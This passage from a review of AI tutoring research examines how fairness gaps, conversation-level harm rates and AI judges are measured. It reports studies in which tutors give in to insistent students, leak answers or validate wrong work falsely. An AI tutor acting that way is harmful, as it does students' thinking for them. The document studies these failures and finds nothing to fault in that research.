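The 0.10 threshold is therefore sensible for 500 untied pairs and nearly useless for 50. GPT-5 mini had at most 150 pairs in each science, so we should expect an average gap of at least about 0.075 even without any bias. Its gap of 0.072 for first language in chemistry is no evidence of unfairness. We also can't compare its gaps fairly with those of the other tutors, because it was tested on fewer questions, which makes chance gaps larger.

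For the other tutors, the answer depends on how many pairs were tied, which the paper doesn't report. The researchers required at least 15 paired questions for an analysis, but that minimum is low. With only 15 untied pairs, even an unbiased tutor would have an average gap more than twice their threshold. The average gap across all tutors, subjects and characteristics was 0.101, about what chance alone would produce if a typical comparison had 80 untied pairs.

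Ties are probably most common for corrective tone and mistake recognition, because these measures apply only after a mistake and a tutor that always softens its corrections gets the same score for both groups. In the two sciences, these measures had average gaps of about 0.15 and 0.17, compared with about 0.08 for each of the other three measures. Real bias could explain the larger gaps, but so could having fewer untied pairs.

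Some of the scaffolding results in maths are harder to dismiss. The scores come from 907 questions for most tutors and can take many values, so there should be fewer ties. For immigration, Qwen2.5-7B had an r of +0.213 and DeepSeek-R1-70B had −0.261. If 400 pairs were untied, both would be more than three standard deviations from zero. But they have opposite signs, so even if both tutors respond to the word "immigrant", they don't share a bias against one group.

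DeepSeek-R1-70B's gap of 0.281 in physics would also be unlikely to arise by chance if each measure had at least 50 untied pairs. Nearly half of that gap comes from the result of −0.632 on mistake recognition. If only 20 pairs were untied on that measure, a result this extreme would occur by chance in roughly one comparison in 80, and the main test contains 300 comparisons.

### Do the published intervals settle the matter?

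The appendix gives a 95% interval for each of the 300 values of r. These intervals should show which values chance could explain. The researchers describe them as bootstrap intervals. To make one, a computer repeatedly draws a new sample of questions from the original set, calculates r each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. More questions should give a narrower interval.

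The printed intervals don't behave like this. GPT-5 mini in maths, with 272 questions, has an r of 0.110 for gender on answer leakage, and an interval from −0.034 to 0.254. DeepSeek-R1-70B, with 907 maths questions, has the same r for immigration on the same measure, and an interval from −0.034 to 0.253. Apart from rounding, the intervals in the tables follow one formula,

r ± (0.10 + 0.40 × the size of r)

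with a maximum of 0.28 on either side, whatever the number of questions.

Some intervals are also too narrow. GPT-5 mini has an r of 0.000 for immigration on mistake recognition in chemistry, with an interval from −0.100 to 0.100. With at most 150 pairs, the interval should extend at least 0.16 on either side.

The researchers count a fairness violation whenever the interval excludes zero. Under the formula, this happens whenever r is larger than about 0.17 in either direction, so the rule is another fixed threshold. Of the 300 intervals, 56 exclude zero, which is close to the 58 or so expected by chance with 80 untied pairs in each comparison. The count would be impressive if these were genuine 95% intervals, because only about 15 of those would exclude zero by chance.

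Readers therefore can't use the intervals to tell bias from chance until the researchers explain how they produced them. The researchers also ran significance tests, but the appendix gives no p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no bias).

### Would the same label give the same lesson twice?

A direct check would be to run each tutor twice with the same label and calculate the average gap between the runs. *EduFair-Bench* has only one conversation for each tutor, question and label, so it doesn't include this comparison.

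Work on medical AI suggests that this baseline could be large. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent ten times on the same invented patients, changing nothing between runs. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. These figures may not apply to tutoring, where a conversation has more chances to diverge because each reply affects the next.

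Bellibatlu and colleagues also show why counting changed decisions is a poor way to find bias. Suppose a tutor opens with a hint 60% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. Two runs for the first group will differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, and two runs for the second will differ 50% of the time, an average of 49%. A run for one group and a run for the other will differ

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%

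of the time. A real difference of ten percentage points raises the rate by only one point, which is the square of 0.1. The better test is to keep track of direction and see whether one group gets the hint more often over many questions. One conversation per label can be enough for that, so the signed values in the EPFL data are useful even without repeated runs. The averages that drop the signs are much less so.

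A model may also change its answer just because the wording changed, whatever the words mean, and repeating the same prompt can't detect this. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in medical questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only reworded one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time.

They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice with two Llama models, including Llama 3.1 8B. When they compared the effects of the changes with those of harmless rewording, only five of 120 tests were significant, and none of the five involved gender. They also used an easier test, which compared the changes with ordinary variation between runs. Fourteen of 24 effects were significant on that test, but 12 of those 14 were not significant when compared with rewording.

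Not every apparent bias is a reaction to wording. With the same method, Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias when two Qwen models classified biographies as a professor's or a nurse's. Changing the person to a woman made "professor" less likely, although it rarely changed the final answer. Yang and colleagues also warn that rewording can slightly alter the meaning, which makes a real bias harder to detect.

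The first-language label might produce a larger gap partly because it changes more words than the gender label does. The gender label swaps one word for another, but the language label replaces "English" with "a language other than English". In one of the tasks that Yang and colleagues tested, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as harmless edits affected more of the text. The EPFL researchers could test whether the wording contributes to the gap by describing the same first language in two ways and measuring the gap between them.

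### Is a more capable tutor fairer?

The researchers conclude that capability and fairness are "largely orthogonal", meaning that knowing a model's capability helps little in predicting its fairness. Llama 3.1 8B, which they call the smallest and weakest of the five models, had the smallest gaps with stated labels. The other four had wider gaps, with no clear relation between gap size and capability.

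Llama 3.1 8B is slightly larger than the two Qwen-based tutors, with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) compared with about seven billion. The paper doesn't give average teaching scores for the five tutors, so readers can't check which ones taught better. When names were the only sign of a student's identity, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap of any tutor.

A better tutor could look less fair on this measure. A tutor that recognises 98% of mistakes will score the same for both groups on most questions, so it will leave far fewer untied pairs than one that recognises 60%. Even if neither tutor is biased, the better one will tend to have a larger r because its r is calculated from fewer pairs. Comparing tutors by the difference between the two groups' recognition rates would avoid this problem.

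These results give no reason to assume that stronger models teach different groups more equally, but five tutors are too few to rule out a link. The researchers describe GPT-5 mini as a frontier model, but it was a small version of a model that OpenAI had already replaced. None of the five was among the leading models when the paper came out, so it is still unknown whether the best current models have similar gaps.

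## When does helping students conflict with treating them fairly?

Suppose two equal-sized groups of students average 60 and 50 out of 100 on a test. Their school can choose tutor A, tutor B or no tutor. Without a tutor, neither average changes.

| Option | Higher group | Lower group | Average gain | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 60 → 72 | 50 → 56 | 9 | 16 |
| Tutor B | 60 → 66 | 50 → 60 | 8 | 6 |
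| No tutor | 60 → 60 | 50 → 50 | 0 | 10 |

A school that wants the most learning overall will choose A. One that wants equal final outcomes will choose B, which leaves the smallest gap, and so will one that gives priority to the students furthest behind, because the lower group does best with B. A school that wants equal learning gains will choose to have no tutor, because both groups then gain nothing. Same treatment and adapted quality concern how the tutor teaches, so test scores alone can't show which option best meets them.

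Choosing no tutor over tutor A would narrow the gap from 16 points to 10, but leave one group 12 points worse off and the other 6. Narrowing a gap by making at least one group worse off is called levelling down. Few people who want equal gains want to level down, and they can rule it out by requiring that no group lose. Having a tutor therefore only appears to conflict with being fair.

The choice between A and B is a real conflict, because each tutor is better for one of the groups. If a point for the lower group is worth w points for the higher group, A is better when

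12 + 6w > 6 + 10w

which means when w is less than 1.5. A school should choose B only if it values a point for the lower group at least one and a half times as much. Even this conflict depends on there being only two tutors, though. A third tutor that brought the groups to 72 and 60 would match the better result for each group, and the school wouldn't have to choose.

### Does the tutor need to know who the student is?

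A tutor needs information about a student to adapt to them, but some of that information can trigger stereotypes. Tan and colleagues found that models changed their feedback on the same essays when told about the student. *EduFair-Bench* looked for similar changes in whole conversations, but its results were less certain.

Helping students mostly doesn't conflict with treating them fairly, because a tutor can usually find out what a student needs directly, which works better than guessing from a label. One question can show whether a student can form the past tense, and a student who needs text read aloud can turn on that feature without mentioning a diagnosis.

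Helpfulness and fairness are hardest to reconcile at the start of the first lesson, when the student hasn't answered anything yet. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) recommends using any available information about a student to begin well, then adjusting as the answers come in. If that information includes the student's group, the tutor will choose the first few problems based on a guess about the group. A short quiz would avoid the guess, but it would take a few minutes.

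### What happens when a model can't see the gap?

To prevent stereotyping, developers can try to hide a student's group from the tutor. Leaving a name out of the prompt is easy, but many tutoring systems also keep a learner model, which uses the student's past answers to estimate what they know. A learner model can pick up differences between groups without being given group labels, so some developers try to remove those differences from the model itself.

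*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) examined what this removal does, using student records from Eedi, from the maths platform ASSISTments and from Britain's Open University. It didn't test a language model or a tutor with real students.

Their models describe each student with a list of numbers, such as recent success and activity. The researchers found the combination of these numbers that best separates two groups of students, and removed it along with a few related combinations. They also removed it from the rules that predict how a student changes from one step to the next, because otherwise the difference between the groups could come back.

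The altered models predicted almost no gap between disadvantaged pupils and the others, although the actual gap had not changed. On Eedi, disadvantaged pupils were 0.085 behind on a running measure of success, but the altered model predicted they were 0.0005 ahead.

The removal also made the predictions much less accurate. The groups differed mainly in how much they knew, so the numbers that separated them also predicted how a student would do next. Removing the same number of random combinations reduced accuracy much less. On ASSISTments, some of this overlap is built in, because the researchers defined the groups by how well their schools performed. The Eedi and Open University results are better evidence, because those groups were defined by characteristics such as financial disadvantage and disability.

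### How much accuracy does hiding a gap cost?

Hounzinhin and colleagues give a formula for the smallest possible cost. Take the best model that predicts from the student's numbers alone, and require it to predict the same average for both groups. Its mean squared error must rise by at least

p₀p₁Δ² / R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the students, and Δ is the gap that the best model predicted before the change. R² is the share of the variation in group membership explained by the numbers describing each student. If a quarter of students are disadvantaged, with a predicted gap of 0.08 and an R² of 0.04, the loss is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.08² / 0.04 = 0.03.

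A small R² means that the model can hardly distinguish the groups. If it still predicts a sizeable gap between them, the few traces of group membership must lie in the information its predictions rely on, so removing the gap causes a larger loss. If the prediction doesn't use anything related to the group, Δ is zero and there is nothing to remove. Halving the predicted gap causes only a quarter of the loss that removing it would.

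The researchers also trained a neural network to predict whether a pupil on Eedi would get the next question right. They measured its errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25. They tried four ways of removing the gap:

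| Method | Share of the predicted gap left | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the group signal from the network's internal state | 61% | 0.008 |
| Do this separately for each topic | 43% | 0.010 |
| Retrain the network with a penalty for predicting a gap | 3% | 0.022 |
| Correct the final predictions | 3% | 0.021 |

Cleaning the network's internal state left much of the gap because the network also used the topic of the next question, and the two groups tended to get questions on different topics. Correcting the final predictions worked, but it lowered the network's AUC from about 0.72 to 0.64. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

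Even an increase of 0.021 can matter, because the errors go in opposite directions for the two groups. Suppose two equal-sized groups get 60% and 50% of their answers right. A model required to predict the same average for both might predict 55%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. A tutor that offers help when predicted success is low would then offer too little to the second group, which is already behind. It would also tend to give that group problems that are too hard and end their practice too early.

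This is why Hounzinhin and colleagues judge fairness by the tutor's decisions and students' learning instead of predicted gaps. They recommend keeping the predictions accurate for each group and applying the fairness requirement to how the tutor uses them, so a low prediction should lead to more help. Accurate predictions don't guarantee this, because a tutor could also respond to a low prediction by setting easy drills all term.

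They also propose estimating how much a correction will reduce predictive accuracy before using it. A developer fits the correction on some classes, estimates the reduction on others and tests it on a third set. On Eedi, the measured reduction fell within the estimated range in all five divisions of the data, although the ranges were one to two times as wide as the estimate. On ASSISTments, every estimate failed the checks. In one division, using the correction anyway raised the Brier score by 0.26, which made the results worse than predicting 50% every time.

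### Is it fair to give some students more help?

Giving weaker students extra help treats students unequally, but it can narrow the gap between them and stronger students. How much this conflicts with fairness depends largely on whether other students get less help as a result.

Hounzinhin and colleagues studied this conflict using two groups of simulated students. They prove that if help works equally well for both groups, redistributing a fixed amount of help can't narrow the predicted gap between them at the next step without lowering one group's predicted knowledge. In the simulation, a tutor that aimed only to raise average knowledge left one group 0.51 behind the other on a scale from 0 to 1, because that group gained less from each unit of help.

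They then programmed a tutor to narrow the knowledge gap without letting either group's predicted average fall below what it would otherwise have been. This narrowed the gap by 0.10 to 0.18 and left neither group worse off, but it took 9% to 14% more help. Giving extra help to the group that was behind worked about as well, and in one setting better. These results come from a single family of simulations that the researchers built, so the effect sizes may be different in a classroom.

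Whether a tutor satisfies a rule that no group may be made worse off also depends on what the school already uses. A school with no tutor can introduce tutor B without making any group worse off. But if the school already uses tutor A, switching to B breaks the rule because it lowers the higher-scoring group's average from 72 to 66.

The conflict is sharper with human tutors because their time is limited. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of dividing human tutors' time among 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one American middle school. In the autumn, the students practised maths on IXL, an adaptive practice program that the paper calls an AI tutor. In the spring, university students joined them as tutors over Zoom twice a week.

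Students who scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test got proactive support, with one tutor for every four students. The tutor checked in without being asked and spent about 7.5 minutes with each student per session. Students at or above the median got reactive support, with one tutor for about every ten students. The tutor helped when students asked, for one to three minutes each.

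The researchers measured growth on a standardised test as a multiple of the growth expected nationally. These are the results for students fairly close to the median:

| Support in spring | Growth in autumn, AI practice only | Growth in spring, with human tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive, for students below the median | 1.19 | 2.18 |
| Reactive, for the others | 1.46 | 1.70 |

Growth rose by 0.99 in the proactive group and 0.24 in the reactive group. Gurung and colleagues report the 0.75 difference as 75% greater improvement for lower-performing students. More precisely, it is three quarters of the growth expected over one spring, which is two or three points on the test. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065), though a similar difference among all the students was.

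The 75% figure doesn't show that proactive support works better than reactive support for weaker students, because no weaker students were assigned to reactive support. They might have gained more than stronger students from any kind of human help. The fairest comparison is at the median, where similar students got different support, and the researchers found no significant difference there.

There are other reasons for caution. No group carried on with AI practice alone in the spring, so something else may have raised the scores. Autumn and spring growth also both depend on the winter test, so if weaker students did unusually badly on it, their autumn growth would look too small and their spring growth too large. Results also varied a lot by grade. The average score rose by 13 points for fifth-graders but only 3 for sixth-graders, against a national norm of 4 for both.

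The gap in skills mastered on IXL widened. Across all the students, those with proactive support went from about 3 skills behind the others to nearly 6 behind, though both groups mastered more skills than before. The policy may therefore have widened this gap while narrowing another.

I think the policy itself is still easy to defend. It gives students unequal amounts of a tutor's time, but the amounts depend on a test score, and anyone can ask for help. Its weakest point is the fixed cut-off, since a student just above the median may need as much help as one just below it. The researchers suggest updating the groups as students' needs change.

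### Can feedback be kind without asking for less?

Students tend to like praise and easy questions, so a tutor can please them by asking less of them.

However, a tutor can be kind without demanding less of students. Under the instructions for scoring tone in *EduFair-Bench*, corrections should be neither discouraging nor falsely validating. A tutor could meet both conditions by saying, "Your method is right, but one step has gone wrong. Can you find it?" Replying "Great work!" to a wrong answer would be falsely validating.

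Helping students can conflict with treating them fairly when a student is about to give up. An easier question may keep them working, and a student who quits learns nothing more from the tutor. The tutor can reasonably ask easier questions for a few minutes, as long as it then makes them harder again and does the same for discouraged students in every group.

Scoring students during a lesson can make a tutor that demands little of them look like a good teacher. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) compared an ordinary chat tutor with one that followed fixed teaching rules. Both used GPT-4o-mini and taught simulated students. The chat tutor gave an average of 6.8 hints per conversation, and the rule-based tutor gave 0.44. The chat tutor's students also appeared to learn more. Their estimated mastery rose by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared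 with 0.40 for the rule-based tutor's students.

Kadir argues that too much help inflated the chat tutor's result. That is plausible, but the extra hints might also have taught the simulated students more, which we can't check because they took no later test without the tutor. If a real tutor gave one group many more hints, someone comparing groups by their success during lessons could wrongly conclude that this group was getting better teaching.

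### Adapting to mastery instead of identity

One proposed way to resolve these conflicts is for the tutor to adapt to what students have shown they can do rather than to who they are. For example, SHAPE's rule for giving answers depends only on which concepts a student has mastered.

Kadir's rule-based tutor is a more complete example. A program uses the student's answers to estimate how likely the student is to have mastered each skill, and the tutor follows fixed rules to choose its next move. For example, a student has to attempt a problem before getting a hint, and moves on once estimated mastery passes 95%. The language model only puts the chosen move into words. Six educators and researchers preferred this tutor's conversations to the chat tutor's in 92% of comparisons.

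A tutor like this can give more help to students who need it without being given their group, and teachers can read and change its rules. The tutor's wording could still vary with a student's identity, because the language model's input includes some of the earlier conversation, which may contain slang or a mention of the student's background. The approach also doesn't settle whether a school should prefer tutor A or tutor B, since that depends on how much the school values each group's gains.

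### What if the measure of mastery is biased?

The strongest objection is that a tutor has to estimate mastery from students' answers, and the estimate may be less accurate for some students. *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) showed how this can happen with Bayesian knowledge tracing, a common method that Kadir's tutor also uses.

The method assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. Let p be the current estimate that they know it, S the chance of a slip by a student who knows it, and G the chance of a lucky guess by one who doesn't. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes

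p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G]

The program then raises the estimate a little, because the student may have learned the skill from that problem. Practice usually stops when the estimate reaches 95%.

Doroudi and Brunskill simulated fast learners, who had a 30% chance of learning a skill from each problem, and slow learners, who had a 5% chance. Both kinds started without the skill. Students had a 20% chance of guessing correctly before they learned it and a 20% chance of slipping afterward. Doroudi and Brunskill then fitted one model to a mixture of the two kinds, and its estimated chance of learning was about 10%.

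Suppose a fast learner and a slow learner each get the first four problems right. The shared model estimates a 97% chance that each of them knows the skill, so practice stops for both. With the correct figures for each kind of student, the chance is 99% for the fast learner but only 84% for the slow one. The two students are treated identically, but the slow learner is much more likely to need another problem.

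Doroudi and Brunskill counted how many students hadn't learned the skill when practice stopped:

| Rule for stopping | Slow learners without the skill | Fast learners without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| A separate model for each kind of learner | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% |

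Small differences can add up over a course. If the chances of missing each of 20 skills were independent, the shared model would leave 68% of slow learners missing at least one, compared with 6% of fast learners. The gap becomes unfairness between groups if one group contains more slow learners, perhaps because its members had worse teaching in the past.

Even so, adapting to estimated mastery was much fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice. A fixed amount would have to include about 46 unnecessary problems per student to get the gap as low as the shared model did with about five. Requiring five correct answers in a row also nearly closes the gap, but it gives each student about ten unnecessary problems.

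A tutor can also learn a student's pace without knowing their group. Tschiatschek and colleagues built a model that starts with several possible learning speeds and gives more weight to those that fit the student's answers. In a simulation with 20 skills, slow and fast learners both mastered about 97% of them, and fast learners needed 120 exercises. With one model shared by all students, slow learners mastered 95% and fast learners almost 100%, but fast learners needed 170 exercises. The researchers had given the adaptive model the two correct speeds to choose from, but it also did fairly well with students whose speed was in between.

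Estimating a student's pace may not help if the tutor's model of learning is wrong. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who improved gradually instead of learning a skill all at once. When the shared model classified the skill as mastered, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate model to each kind of learner left the same 11-point gap. A model that allowed for gradual learning brought both to about 95%. SHAPE also treats every concept as either mastered or not, so it may have a similar weakness.

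Making predictions equally accurate for both groups doesn't solve the problem either. In another simulation, Tschiatschek and colleagues used a model with an AUC of 0.67 for each of two groups, but one group mastered 29% of the skills and the other 75%. With the correct model for each group, the AUCs were unequal (0.74 and 0.67), but both groups mastered about 96%.

Some evidence from real students shows unequal accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four neural networks for knowledge tracing on nearly 16 million answers from Eedi. AUC was 0.018 to 0.023 lower for disadvantaged pupils than for other pupils. This gap doesn't show whether a tutor would overestimate or underestimate what disadvantaged pupils know, and the paper doesn't claim that a tutor would harm them. The paper also cites an earlier audit of Bayesian knowledge tracing that found nearly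 equal performance across groups.

Neither of two common remedies applied to the networks narrowed the difference on Eedi: changing how much each training example counted, or training the network to hide a pupil's group.

The most accurate of the four networks also had the largest difference between groups. Its overall AUC was 0.807, compared with 0.765 for the next best, and its difference between groups was 0.023, compared with 0.018. Dang and colleagues suggest returning to an older design as one option when a network fails a fairness check. But if other pupils' AUC rose by about as much as the overall figure, disadvantaged pupils' AUC rose by nearly 0.04 too. Returning to the older design would then be levelling down, because it would narrow the difference by making predictions worse for both groups.

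## How far can scores for whole conversations be trusted?

Many comparisons between tutors rely on scores for whole conversations. A conversation is harder to score than a single message because everything the tutor writes affects what the student writes next.

Suppose two students think that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The first student's tutor asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, and the student sees the problem. The second student's tutor says "Have another look", and the student sends 2/5 again. By the third turn, the tutor who gave the hint is helping with common denominators, while the vague tutor is still dealing with the original mistake. If an evaluator measures how often each tutor recognises mistakes, the vague tutor gets several easy chances to score and the better tutor gets few or none.

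In MRBench, every tutor writes a single reply to the same conversation, which avoids this problem, but the evaluator never sees how the conversation continues. Kochmar and colleagues note the same limitation in the BEA 2025 competition and say that later work should evaluate full dialogues.

### The same leak at turn 2 and turn 9

Suppose two tutors each spend ten turns on 1/2 + 1/3, and each gives away the answer once. A student has to work out four things: that 2/5 is too small, that both fractions can be written in sixths, that they become 3/6 and 2/6, and that these add to 5/6.

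| | Leak at turn 2 | Leak at turn 9 |
|---|---|---|
| What the student had worked out | 2/5 is too small | Everything except the final addition |
| What the tutor gave away | The other three steps | The final addition |
| Turns without a leak | 90% | 90% |
| Steps the student worked out | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

*EduFair-Bench* scores a dialogue by averaging over its turns, which gives both tutors 90% even though one did most of the student's work at turn 2. If each conversation ended when the tutor gave the answer, the early leak would count as one turn in two and the late leak as one in nine. The scores would then differ, but only because one conversation was shorter.

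Counting the steps that the student worked out is better, but a scorer also has to read what follows a leak. After the early leak, the tutor might spend the other eight turns on two new sums that the student solves alone, so the leak would have served as a worked example. After the late leak, the tutor might say goodbye without checking whether the student could do another sum.

Occasional mistakes also add up. If a tutor has a 10% chance of leaking the answer on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one leak in ten turns is

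1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

So a tutor that passes 90% of single-message tests could still give away the answer in most of its lessons.

### Do good single replies predict good conversations?

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) compared tutors' behaviour in single exchanges and in conversations about maths, physics and chemistry. It tested ten open models and GPT-5 mini on 3,135 single messages and 2,820 conversations, all designed to elicit bad teaching. In the conversations, the student became more insistent over five to eight turns. In one, the student starts by asking about the prices of white and brown socks and ends by begging the tutor to solve the whole problem.

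Three AI judges voted on whether the tutor had caused harm. The researchers distinguish eleven kinds of harm, including doing the student's thinking for them, discouraging curiosity and getting facts wrong.

The best-known result is that "pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in conversations. But this covers only one of the eleven kinds of harm, in which students trust the AI too much, depend on it or become attached to it. The average over all eleven rose by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry, and by 11 in maths. Harm from false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

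Some of the jump to 77.8% may come from how the researchers counted failures. Their physics percentages are consistent with giving each conversation a single verdict, in which case the tutor would have had five to eight chances to fail per conversation. Suppose a tutor always had a 17.7% chance of failing on a turn, and one failure made the whole conversation count as a failure. Then 62% of five-turn conversations and 79% of eight-turn conversations would fail, even though the tutor got no worse as the conversation went on.

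The students in the conversations also pushed harder than those in the single exchanges, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of pressure. The researchers wrote the students' messages in advance, so a student keeps pleading for help even after an excellent explanation.

The change in the models' ranking is better evidence that single-message tests can mislead. The next table compares GPT-5 mini with Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model tested, on physics. The top row weights all eleven kinds of harm equally.

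| Harm rate in physics | GPT-5 mini, single exchange | GPT-5 mini, conversation | Qwen2.5-72B, single exchange | Qwen2.5-72B, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eleven kinds | 34% | 74% | 58% | 57% |
| Letting students avoid the thinking | 16% | 76% | 67% | 76% |
| Undermining motivation | 33% | 98% | 64% | 59% |
| False or misleading information | 4% | 0% | 47% | 3% |

On this average, GPT-5 mini ranked first of the eleven models in single exchanges but seventh in conversations. Conversations give a model more chances to fail, but every model faced the same conversations, so this doesn't easily explain GPT-5 mini's drop in rank. A school that relied on the single-exchange results would have chosen a tutor that gave in to persistent students more than most. All these models are now old. Newer ones may resist better, which is a reason to test them in conversations too.

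### What can an AI judge recognise?

Hazra and colleagues couldn't have scored so many conversations without AI judges, and few evaluators could. The BEA 2025 competition, which tested such judges, ranked them by a score called macro F1. For each label, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels, "yes", "to some extent" and "no". It is stricter than accuracy because a judge can't do well by ignoring the rarer labels. On mistake identification, a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 74% of the time but have a macro F1 of 28%.

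| What the judge looks for | Accuracy of always answering "yes" | Best accuracy | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tutor recognise the mistake? | 74% | 88% | 72% |
| Did the tutor locate it? | 58% | 77% | 60% |
| Did the tutor give good guidance? | 53% | 71% | 58% |
| Is the next step clear? | 49% | 76% | 71% |

The best judges were fairly good at telling whether a tutor had noticed a mistake and whether the student would know what to do next. They were much worse at telling whether the tutor had found the right mistake or given useful guidance. To tell that, a judge has to compare the reply with the student's working, not just spot a phrase like "there's a small mistake".

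The judges are only partly to blame for the disagreement. Human markers also disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The hardest conversation for the teams was about a badly worded problem on sharing cookies, sweets and brownies so that each person gets "the same number of each dessert". The student reasonably took this to mean as many cookies as brownies, and some of the AI tutors were confused too.

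Judges' error rates also vary from tutor to tutor, which can distort a ranking. On average across all the teams' entries, the judges disagreed with the human labels on 42% of replies by Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those by expert human teachers, but only 18% of those by Phi-3, a small model that often wrote incoherent replies. It seems easier to recognise terrible teaching than to mark an expert's subtle reply.

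A newer general model did not solve the problem. In *AITutor-EvalKit*, Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the same test, and it matched the human labels 66% of the time on average. Their own much smaller model, trained on replies that people had labelled, matched them 72% of the time.

Training can also go wrong. In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran 120 experiments with five open models. Their best score for mistake identification was 77%, but none of their scores for mistake location were above 53%. When they let one trained model reason before giving its verdict, its score for mistake identification fell from 72% to 22%, because it started solving the maths problem instead of marking the tutor.

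These scores come from the competition's development data, which can give higher results than a fresh test. In the comparison table, a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 68% for mistake location, but the team that built it won that part of the competition's final test with only 60%.

### Judging a longer stretch of dialogue

All these judges marked single replies. *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents* (Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis, 2025) reports a small pilot with longer extracts. GPT-4o wrote six extracts of 15 turns each, in which a tutor helps a student plan how to move a school's paper registers onto computers. In half of them, the tutor uses the Socratic style of teaching by asking questions. Twelve people and a version of Google's LearnLM answered the same questions about each extract.

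The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. If p is the share of cases where the human and the judge agree, and c is the share where they would agree by chance,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

| Question about the tutor | Typical agreement (κ) |
|---|---|
| Is the tone encouraging? | 0.97 |
| Is the next step clear? | 0.83 |
| Does the tutor help without giving the answer? | 0.62 |
| Does the conversation flow naturally? | 0.39 |
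| Does the tutor acknowledge the student's mistake? | 0.28 |
| Does the tutor correctly recognise a mistake? | 0.20 |

Recognising mistakes was the easiest quality to judge in the competition but the hardest in the pilot. This is probably because every conversation in the competition contained a mistake or some confusion just before the tutor's reply, while the judge in the pilot had to read 15 turns and decide whether the student had made a mistake at all. Someone scoring a real lesson also has to read through the conversation and decide this.

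The pilot's figures are very rough because, with only six extracts, a single disagreement can lower kappa from 1 to 0.67. Five of the twelve people also said they weren't familiar with the Socratic method, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Both studies suggest that judges score qualities visible in the tutor's words, such as warmth or a clear instruction, better than qualities that depend on the student's thinking. The AI judges in the TutorMoments test similarly recognised scaffolding far more reliably than a push for harder thinking.

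How much a judge's errors matter depends on how the evaluator uses the labels. Random errors partly cancel out in an average over thousands of turns, but not when the evaluator is checking whether the tutor ever leaked the answer during a conversation. A judge that wrongly reports a leak on a random 5% of turns will wrongly flag about 40% of ten-turn conversations that had no leak, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

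### Could the judge itself be unfair?

AI judges have known biases. *Elmes* (2026), which describes a system for writing scoring criteria, cites studies showing that judges favour longer answers, answers shown in a particular position and their own writing.

A judge that scores long replies higher could create a false gap between groups. Suppose a tutor gives a student who is new to English the same hint as everyone else, but in shorter sentences. That is good teaching, but the judge may mark it down. It may also reward a tutor that gives the student too much explanation.

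The student's language could also mislead the judge directly. A student who writes "it don't get no bigger" about a fraction may have understood the maths. If the judge takes the grammar for a mathematical mistake, it will penalise the tutor for moving on without correcting it. The tutor's score then falls for students who speak that dialect, even though the tutor taught them well.

The reassuring results on dialect and maths marking may not carry over to conversations, where the judge has to infer what the student understood.

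An evaluator can test a judge for this bias by having people rewrite only the student's messages in finished conversations, putting them into standard English without changing their mathematical content. If the tutor's scores change, the judge must be responding to the student's language. The evaluator should also remove any mention of the student's group from what the judge reads, because this information may change the kind of teaching the judge rewards.

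### Students who are too good to be true

Many conversation tests also rely on simulated students. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic such students are, using nearly 2,000 online maths conversations between human tutors and middle-school students on the Eedi platform. They gave a model each conversation up to a certain point, asked it to write the student's next message, and compared that message with what the real student wrote.

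Some models received only instructions, while others had extra training on real students' messages. One model, called the oracle, had an unfair advantage because it could read a summary of how the student behaved in the whole conversation, including their mistakes.

| Simulated student | Same kind of message as the real student | Same error, when the real student made one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with simple instructions | 50% | 2% |
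| GPT-4.1 with the summary (oracle) | 51% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on real students | 68% | 5% |

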